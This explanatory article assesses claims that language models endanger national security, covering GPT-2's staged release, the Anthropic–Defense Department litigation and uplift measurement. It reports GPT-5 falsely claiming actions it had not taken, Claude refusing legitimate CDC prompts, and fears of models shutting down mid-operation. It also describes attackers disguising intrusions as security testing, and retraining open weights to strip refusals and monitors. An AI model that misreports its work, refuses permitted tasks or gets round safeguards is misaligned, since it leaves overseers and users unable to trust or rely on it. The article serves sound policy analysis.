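# Can general-purpose language models pose a national security risk, and how the claim is assessed

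## What it means to call a language model a national security risk

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which is enough for it to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced a model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Since then other developers and several governments have described particular models as dangers to national security, and critics have replied that such descriptions are exaggerated or self-serving. The phrase "national security risk" covers claims that have little in common. It can mean that a terrorist could use a chatbot to do harm, or that a foreign army could use a stolen copy of a model. In 2026 the US Defense Department used the phrase for one of its own suppliers.

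### The models and how people reach them

A model begins as billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, with random values. Training software feeds it passages of text, has it predict each next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly when the prediction is off. After enough text the predictions become good, and developers train the model further on sample answers and on tasks that software can grade, such as programming problems. Developers don't write in rules for chemistry or for breaking into computers. Any skill the finished model has in either comes from training, and developers find out how skilled it is by testing it.

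*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A general-purpose language model is a foundation model that works mainly with text. The paper's example of an unexpected ability comes from OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Users could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it in words, which nobody had trained it to do. This generality makes such models difficult for security officials, because the maker cannot list in advance everything a model will be good at, whereas the maker of a missile guidance chip knows what the chip is for. Any flaw in the model also passes to the products that other firms build on it.

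Who can control a model's use depends on how people access it. Most people use a model as a service, where the weights stay on the company's computers, the user sends text over the internet, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and retrain them, and no one can recall the copies. Some models also run in private installations. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the US Defense Department has used one such installation of Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model Claude for national security work, since March 2025, and Anthropic cannot see what the department asks it.

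An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent with access to a company's network can examine how that network is laid out, whereas a chatbot can only explain how such networks are usually laid out. Lin noted that the danger from a model's mistakes grows when an agent works with little or no supervision.

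Safeguards are measures meant to keep a capable model from doing harm. Lin describes three layers of them in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate software monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree by contract to a usage policy that forbids certain applications. Companies may also limit who gets access to a model. These safeguards don't necessarily remove the underlying ability, and much of the protection depends on where the model runs. On Claude Gov, the monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read, and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce the usage policy. Models with open weights have even less protection, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the monitor and retrain the model not to refuse.

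### Hazard, risk and the scale of harm

Most of the abilities that worry governments are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful both to engineers who want to repair them and to criminals who want to exploit them. Finding a flaw takes the same work in either case, so removing the ability from the model would also take it away from engineers.

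A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity, which is also how the EU's AI Act defines it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 3*). A crate of dynamite is a hazard wherever it is stored, but the risk depends on who can get to it and how many people live nearby. Showing that a model can answer dangerous questions establishes a hazard, but not how likely or severe the harm would be.

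The size of a possible harm can matter more than the average harm per year. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people averages 100 deaths a year, fewer than die on the roads in many countries. Governments still treat the two differently because a country can absorb steady losses far more easily than a huge, sudden one.

The word "national" adds a requirement of scale. Harm is national when ordinary institutions such as police, banks and insurers cannot contain it, as with an epidemic, a long power failure across a region or the loss of military secrets. Email fraud ruins individuals, but those institutions deal with it more or less well. The line between crime and national harm is blurred. In May 2021 a gang seeking a ransom from Colonial Pipeline caused the company to shut the main fuel line to the US east coast for several days, and the extortion became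 a problem for the White House. Still, much of the harm people do with language models is plain crime, and evidence of crime does not by itself establish a danger to the state.

### Three different claims

People who call a model a national security risk may mean that hostile people will misuse it, that a rival state will acquire the capability, or that a state will be harmed through a model it has adopted. Evidence for one of these claims may provide no support for another.

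The most familiar risk is misuse by a threat actor, the usual term for a person, group or state that might use a model to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had passed the work off as legitimate security testing. The account is Anthropic's own, but it describes a real operation.

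A separate worry is that a model could make a rival state more capable, even through uses its makers would not recognise as abuse. An army might use it to sort intelligence reports, for example, much as other customers use it for paperwork. The rival may steal a model's weights, train its own model on a stronger one's answers, or download weights that a developer has published. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had built ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work, on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but they could not prevent it once the model had been downloaded. It is doubtful that the army gained much, because the version was small and already dated. By 2026 it also had better Chinese models to choose from. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington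 defence institute CNAS, describes the Chinese army as looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems as Chinese models improve.

Harm through a state's own model can come from the model or from its supplier. The model may do something that nobody intended. CNAS notes that in tests on conversations typical of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes generated false claims that it had taken certain actions, even though its written reasoning showed otherwise. This is a nuisance in an office, but in an intelligence agency it could put a false report in front of someone deciding whether to use force.

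The supplier problem reached the courts in 2026. The previous autumn, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) had asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit every lawful use. Anthropic dropped all but two, its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and within days Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated it a "supply chain risk" to national security. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael described the concern that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

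Little in the record supports that fear. In her 27 August ruling for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and so cannot change it or switch it off. A deployed model is a fixed set of numbers. Updating it means replacing the whole model, and the department and its cloud suppliers test the new version first. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed to an email that Michael sent Anthropic's chief executive on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She held that the statute concerns sabotage by an adversary, not an open dispute over contract terms.

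An appeals court in Washington took another view of a parallel designation under a different statute. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This could happen without sabotage, because a model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse at a bad moment. A milder problem had already occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners on a remedy.

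According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology is part of the Secretary's responsibility. This reasoning concerns who may make the judgement more than how likely the failure is. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree.

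The episode does document a simpler kind of dependence. A ministry that builds one company's model into its systems cannot quickly switch to another, whoever is right about the contract. In June 2026, about three months after the order to remove Claude, Michael said the department's move to other suppliers was roughly two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk.

The main subject here is misuse by hostile people, the concern developers usually have when they hold a model back. The department's case against Anthropic, by contrast, did not rest on Claude being too capable for public release.

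### Two legal definitions

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and is very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety (Federal Register, 2023). It gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

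A model whose safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request still meets this definition if it has the underlying ability. Developers of qualifying models had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, but they remained free to release the models. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used "foundation model" as shorthand for the order's term but cautioned that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities.

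The definition lost its legal force when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, uses the term "covered frontier model", which is based on cyber capability alone. The order leaves agencies to work out the definition through a classified testing process.

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the AI Act Service Desk. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a danger that comes specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of such models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, or to society at large. The risk must also be able to spread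 "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other firms build on the model.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. As a practical test under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). That is about thirty times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The European Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, and it can change the threshold. Computation is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model with specialised training may be more useful to an attacker in one field than a larger one.

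"Systemic risk" is much broader than national security. A model that spread unfair treatment through thousands of hiring tools might well qualify. It is also easier to show that a model meets either definition than to show that it endangers a country, because a regulator can apply either one without showing that anyone would attempt an attack or that it would succeed.

### The argument in five premises

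For misuse of a particular model to threaten a nation, five things have to be true.

1. The model has a dangerous capability. It can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it.
2. People with harmful intent can reach that capability, whether through the company's service, by getting round its safeguards, or by downloading or stealing the weights.
3. The model adds to what those people could already do. The addition is called uplift, and the comparison is with a baseline: whatever they could use without it, such as the internet or models already released. The risk that a release adds beyond the baseline is its marginal risk.
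4. The remaining obstacles do not stop them. An attack may still need materials, practised hands, money and time.
5. The harm is large even after defenders respond with repairs, medicines, police work or backup systems.

The claim that a model is a national security risk depends on several premises, and it fails if any one of them is false. Suppose a developer warns that its new model can find flaws in the software that runs a city's water pumps. If the flaws are imaginary, the model has no dangerous capability. If they are real, the developer is right about what the model can do, but the claim can still fail for other reasons. Only forty vetted engineers may be able to use the model, or a free scanning program may find the same flaws. Attackers may be unable to get from the water company's office network to the pumps. Or they may get in, but the operators switch to manual control within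 the hour and nobody loses water.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar breakdown. It analyses each danger by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability to identify which combinations could produce a concrete threat. Those headings correspond loosely to the premises about capability, access and obstacles. The lack of a heading for the baseline is a gap, because a hostile actor could use a capable model and still gain nothing beyond what a search engine offers.

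Each premise holds to a degree, so an analyst can give it a probability. An analyst who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises, given the ones before it, should be about 33 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.8 to the fifth power). Estimates like this can easily be too low. An analyst who considers each premise in isolation will miss the connections between them. For example, a model strong enough to be dangerous is also more likely to offer something that older tools do not. The calculation also covers only one route to harm. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, although real routes overlap, so the true figure would differ.

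A critic can refute a particular warning by showing that one of its five premises is false. To show that a model poses no such risk at all, the critic must do this for every kind of weapon, target and attacker, while whoever issues the warning needs to show only one route on which all five premises hold.

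## GPT-2 and the first decision to withhold a language model

GPT-2 was the first language model that a laboratory announced and then withheld. OpenAI was worried about propaganda and spam rather than weapons. The model was weak by later standards, and enough time has passed to compare OpenAI's warning with what happened.

### The announcement

OpenAI described GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*, on 14 February 2019. The model had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter out low-quality pages, the researchers used only those linked from posts on the forum Reddit with an approval score of at least three.

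GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it beat the previous records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without special training for any of them. It was still well behind specialised systems at translating, summarising and answering questions. Its writing startled people because it could continue from an opening sentence in the same style for a page or more. In the best-known sample, it continued a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes as a plausible news report, although it gave the animals four horns just after mentioning their "distinctive horn". About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

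OpenAI named four ways in which people might abuse such a model:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money)

OpenAI withheld the weights of the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with that model.

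The company called both the decision and its public discussion of it an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but aimed to limit who could do so at first, give the field time to discuss the consequences, and revisit the question publicly after six months.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not contain the words "too dangerous to release", though people often attribute them to the company. The phrase comes from press coverage, and The Next Web blamed headlines for leaving the public with the idea. When the full model came out that November, the security company Sophos (2019) still ran a headline about an AI wordsmith "too dangerous to be released". OpenAI had said that it did not know whether the model was too dangerous and wanted time to find out, so a harmless release does not prove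 it wrong, as it would have if OpenAI had declared the model too dangerous.

Fear of misuse was one of several reasons the staff withheld GPT-2. According to *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study based on interviews with AI researchers, people had told the team not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018, and concern about misuse grew as the samples improved during training. A senior employee also described the decision as "a symbolic thing". He argued that if laboratories did not start changing their publication habits while it still looked like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered. The staff were also watching Google, which had mentioned in January that its own new design might write long, realistic articles. They expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to frame the subject first.

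### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release," which means publishing a family of models in order of size, with time after each one to look for harm before deciding on the next. The company also shared the larger versions privately with research partners.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
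| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and a first study of detection |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Detection model and a description of known biases |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

The partners measured some of what had only been guessed in February. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news stories written by GPT-2 and real ones from the New York Times. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of readers in one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for the Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72 per cent figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

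Researchers at Cornell later had readers rate the credibility of text from different sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model, since the 774-million model was already public. This is an early example of judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. The method has a weakness when a developer releases in stages, because each version looks like a small addition to the one before. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million model, more than four times the gain from the last step.

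Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They further trained copies of the model on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The copies produced propaganda for each, but the test did not show that the propaganda would recruit anyone or that extremist groups were short of material.

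OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full GPT-2 model's output, but the company thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Such high accuracy is needed because most text is written by people. Suppose that a machine wrote one in every hundred posts on a website, and that a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine posts, so about five of every six flagged posts were written by people. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

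OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It sorted possible attackers into three tiers. Those in the lowest had little skill or money and might try the model out of curiosity or conviction. Those in the middle could program well enough to build a working tool for spam or fraud. Those at the top were well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. Staff read online forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people who did not seem able to carry it out. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

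Reading forums is a reasonable way to find amateurs, but it reveals very little about a state intelligence service, which does not discuss its plans there and could train its own model. The finding was therefore mostly about the people least able to do serious damage. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated groups could copy the model without its help.

### The objections, and the students who copied the model

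Many researchers thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of a model the same team had published months earlier, and specialists saw it as one more step in a crowded field. Davide Nunes joked on Twitter that his grandmother had built a superb common-sense engine but kept it back because in unskilled hands "it could become a president somewhere". Shevlane points out that a powerful new ability both earns scientific credit and creates risk, so any laboratory that warns about the risk also sounds as if it is claiming the credit. The critics' suspicion was therefore natural, but the announcement would have sounded much the same if OpenAI had been entirely sincere.

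Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, thought the academics who saw nothing new were missing the point, because everyone outside the field who had seen the results from him was amazed. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He assumed it would take ten times the computing used for the earlier GPT, or about 80 graphics processors for a month, which would cost $50,000 to rent. Trial and error might double that cost. Buying eight processors and running them for ten months would cost about $20,000.

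Howard concluded from this that withholding the model would buy at least a couple of months to prepare, much as people who find a flaw in software warn its maker before publishing the details. But he also concluded that the delay would hold back some of the defenders more than the most dangerous users, because $100,000 is very little for a foreign government that wants to swing an election and a lot for a small group trying to detect or answer the propaganda. Asked whether OpenAI should publish, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

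Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for releasing the model in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, where knowing about the danger gives no protection, from deceptive ones such as Photoshop, which lose much of their power once everybody knows about them. He concluded that publicity would protect people better than secrecy, and that secrecy would damage a field that had advanced quickly by sharing its work. He thought any delay should be short and end on a fixed date. The Photoshop comparison is helpful only up to a point, because knowing that machines can write news makes readers warier but does not tell them which articles are false, and they may start to doubt true ones as well.

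In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and planned to publish it. The work had taken him about 200 hours and some $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided for free. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, talked him through the possible misuses but did not quite convince him. Leahy changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI. The researcher said that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that the field needed a habit of caution before more dangerous systems arrived, and Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first to break it. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, but he still withheld it, explaining in an *Addendum* that it might save someone else part of the work.

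Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, did publish a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, in August 2019. It performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most measures and better than the 774-million version. *OpenGPT-2*, the account they wrote with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. They had actually used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google. Most of it was wasted, because they made ten attempts and the first was the best. Copying the model was easy for people with a sponsor like Google. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's processors, which gave the company its own reason to help. Google also asked the pair to publish quietly.

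Cohen also argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large models are the best tools for detecting text from similar models. OpenAI's experiments partly support him, because detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate. But in May the company had already published about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2, including the ones it was withholding, so that outsiders could train a detector without the weights.

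### Was the delay reasonable?

In March 2025, OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety that treated its caution over GPT-2 in February 2019 as disproportionate. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected publicly. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He accepted that publishing the model immediately would probably have been fine, but said this did not make it responsible given what anyone knew then.

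Brundage's argument is stronger, because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones. The wait was also short and had few drawbacks, since researchers could work with smaller models from the first day and some partners had the larger ones. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a comparable model. That delay was a modest benefit, but about what OpenAI had promised.

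The argument that waiting is reversible would justify withholding any model forever unless the developer says what it is waiting for. OpenAI set a date for more discussion but no date or test for release. The evidence behind its warning was also thin. Clark (2024), who had by then co-founded the rival company Anthropic, recalls in *Import AI 375* that the team had an experiment on fake news articles but nothing comparable to back its warning about impersonation. That kind of evidence can support a few months' delay, but it would not have supported a law against publishing such models.

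The monitoring may also have had only limited influence on the final release. OpenAI gave the small gain in credibility as one reason, but it also said it was completing the programme to give others an example of staged release. The senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had played a part. By then Salesforce, an American software company, had published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users specify the style and subject of the text, so withholding GPT-2 any longer would have offered very little protection.

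### From staged release to the LLaMA leak

OpenAI also wanted to set an example, and several laboratories followed it, at least for a while. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team disagreed with OpenAI about the danger, but in May 2019 it published only the smaller versions. It sent the largest to researchers who asked by email, after little more than a Google search of their names. In September it published that version too. Hugging Face, a company committed to open models, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also held back, though it said the risk of fake news was overrated.

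NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google withheld the weights of larger models over the following months. The senior OpenAI employee credited the GPT-2 debate with some of these decisions, saying that NVIDIA had wanted to avoid bad publicity and that Microsoft was worried about the risks of generated text. He had an interest in believing this, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers who built those models. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep an expensive product private. OpenAI's example probably had some effect, but nobody has measured how much.

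Withholding GPT-2 also provoked people. Clark suspects that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model, because some researchers set out to prove the company wrong. Leahy's account is consistent with this, since he told Shevlane that making something off limits makes it more enticing. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published open models. Gokaslan and Cohen had assembled their own training data because OpenAI withheld its data, and people were still downloading theirs close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

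OpenAI soon stopped releasing its main models in stages. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a paid service, which brought in money and gave the company the control over users that it had lost with GPT-2 once the weights were public. After GPT-3, it is hard to tell whether the company's release decisions came from caution or ordinary business, because both were reasons to keep the weights private.

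*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) traces how other developers released their models between 2018 and 2022. Irene Solaiman had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before joining Hugging Face. She describes options ranging from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, paid services and downloads for approved users in between. After GPT-2, large companies increasingly kept their most powerful language models closed, while models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end. The most open large systems tended to come from groups founded to develop open models, such as EleutherAI and BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers.

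Solaiman warned that limiting downloads to approved people is unreliable, because any of them can pass the files on. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had already leaked 12 days after its makers began offering it as a service. Within weeks of her paper, the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked too. Meta had announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could copy them. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence, which allowed most commercial uses.

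By 2023, developers had two stable choices in practice. They could keep a model's weights on their own machines or assume that everyone would have them. Developers still used staged release, but mainly to widen access to a hosted service. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026 was a staged release of this later kind, although commentators compared it with GPT-2.

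### What happened to the propaganda

All four misuses that OpenAI listed did occur. Clark concedes that most came years later, with much better models, and that as of 2024 they had mattered less than he had expected. He thinks the most disruptive use so far was one the team had not listed, mass-producing poor writing to earn money online. He thinks the team went wrong by imagining attackers with OpenAI's own skills. Abuse became common once chatbots were easy enough for anybody to use. By then there was little point in keeping GPT-2 secret. Clark estimated that training it cost about $250 in 2024, compared with perhaps $50,000 in 2019.

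States have used language models for propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its services, from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. It rated none of them above two on a scale of reach from one to six, where two means that an operation posts on several platforms without catching on among real communities. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of abusive accounts, including some used for fraud and hacking. It said most of them used AI to speed up familiar methods.

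The company that publishes these reports has a reason to present its product as under control, and the reports cover only its own service, so they would not include an operation running on downloaded weights. Outside researchers have studied at least one campaign directly. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) examined a website with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in 2023 to rewrite articles from other outlets. This saved the propagandists work, and the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found these articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

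People can find machine-written text credible without being persuaded by it. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, a Cornell study of GPT-2, readers found the stories credible, but none of the sets of stories changed their attitudes to immigration. Later models did better. For *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write articles based on real foreign propaganda and tested them on 8,221 Americans. About 24 per cent of people who had read nothing agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the originals and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. So a year or so after OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full, a language model could write propaganda nearly as persuasive as the human-written originals.

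In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Talking to a model moved opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent more than reading a short message from it. The most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which had been a common fear, added very little. Supplying many factual claims worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

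*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found smaller effects during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when views were harder to change. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points. Even the US shift is large for political persuasion, since a television advertisement usually has a fraction of that effect.

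This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, and it makes the original worry look less foolish than it did in the few years after that. But the participants had agreed to take part and gave the model several minutes of attention. A foreign agency has to find people who will do that, keep its accounts from being closed, and compete with everything else those people read. Automating the writing does not solve those problems, which may be why the operations OpenAI caught in 2024 reached so few people. A popular chatbot already has an audience, so its owner, or someone who could secretly alter its answers, would be much better placed to sway an election than the spammers OpenAI had in mind.

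## Uplift and marginal risk: how much a model adds, and compared with what

OpenAI justified the last GPT-2 release partly by arguing that the new model added little to the version already public. Any such argument depends on how the developer measures the addition and what it compares the model with. Different choices can make the same model look harmless or alarming, even if every measurement is accurate.

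### Ratios, differences and expected harm

Suppose that a person who attempts an attack succeeds with probability p0 without a model and p1 with it. An analyst can express the uplift as a ratio, p1 / p0, or as a difference, p1 − p0. Neither figure measures harm. For that, the analyst also needs to know how many people try and how much damage a success does:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity

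In an invented example, a hundred novices each make one attempt with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.1. Twenty experts each make one attempt with a 10 per cent chance, so their expected total is 2. A new model then multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.4.

| Group | Expected successes without the model | With the model | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 novices | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
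| The same novices, if the model also triples their attempts | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 20 experts | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The model improves novices and experts by the same ratio, yet it adds twenty times as many successes among the experts. Novices would have to make more than six times as many attempts before their gain matched the experts'. This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Ratios are also misleading when the success rate without the model is very low or very high. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite, while an expert who already succeeds 80 per cent of the time cannot improve by more than a quarter.

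Among novices, the extra attempts a model prompts matter more than the skill it adds, but researchers know much less about the extra attempts. In an uplift trial, researchers ask every volunteer to attempt the task, so the trial cannot show whether access to a model would lead more people to try.

Many trials also score written plans instead of counting successes, and a score does not convert directly into a probability of success. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, all of which must be right. If a model raises the chance of getting each step right from 50 to 70 per cent, the average score rises 1.4-fold, but the chance that the whole plan is right rises about 29-fold, from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. If the plan also needs an eleventh step that the person cannot get right with or without the model, the chance stays at zero despite the same improvement on the other ten.

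In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should decide in advance whom the participants represent, what they may use without the model, and how large an effect counts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, also distinguishes help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. One group planned with a search engine for a day and revised with the model the next. The other two groups had one day each, one with only the search engine and the other with the model from the start. No group had a second day without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may come from the extra time.

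All the participants in that study were non-experts. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Testing non-experts makes sense if the fear is that a model will increase the number of capable attackers. But the results don't show how much a model helps people who are already competent, who account for most of the added harm in the example above.

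### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond the baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor and Bommasani had already recommended it in a policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises.

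They were trying to explain why researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Some had shown that an open model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Others had replied that this information was on the internet anyway. Both were right, but only the reply addressed what the model added. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps, adapted from computer security:

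1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image generators let someone with no skill target a particular person and run the software on a phone. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because such tools had existed for years and defenders could use the new ones too. The low rating was based on the models of early 2024 and on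 a stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

The paper acknowledges that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, and that its method neither weighs a model's benefits nor covers dangers that nobody has thought of. Readers can easily miss the first caution and take "nobody has shown that this model adds risk" to mean "this model adds no risk". Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. This does not count against the six steps, but it is worth noticing that such organisations benefit when evidence of risk is scarce.

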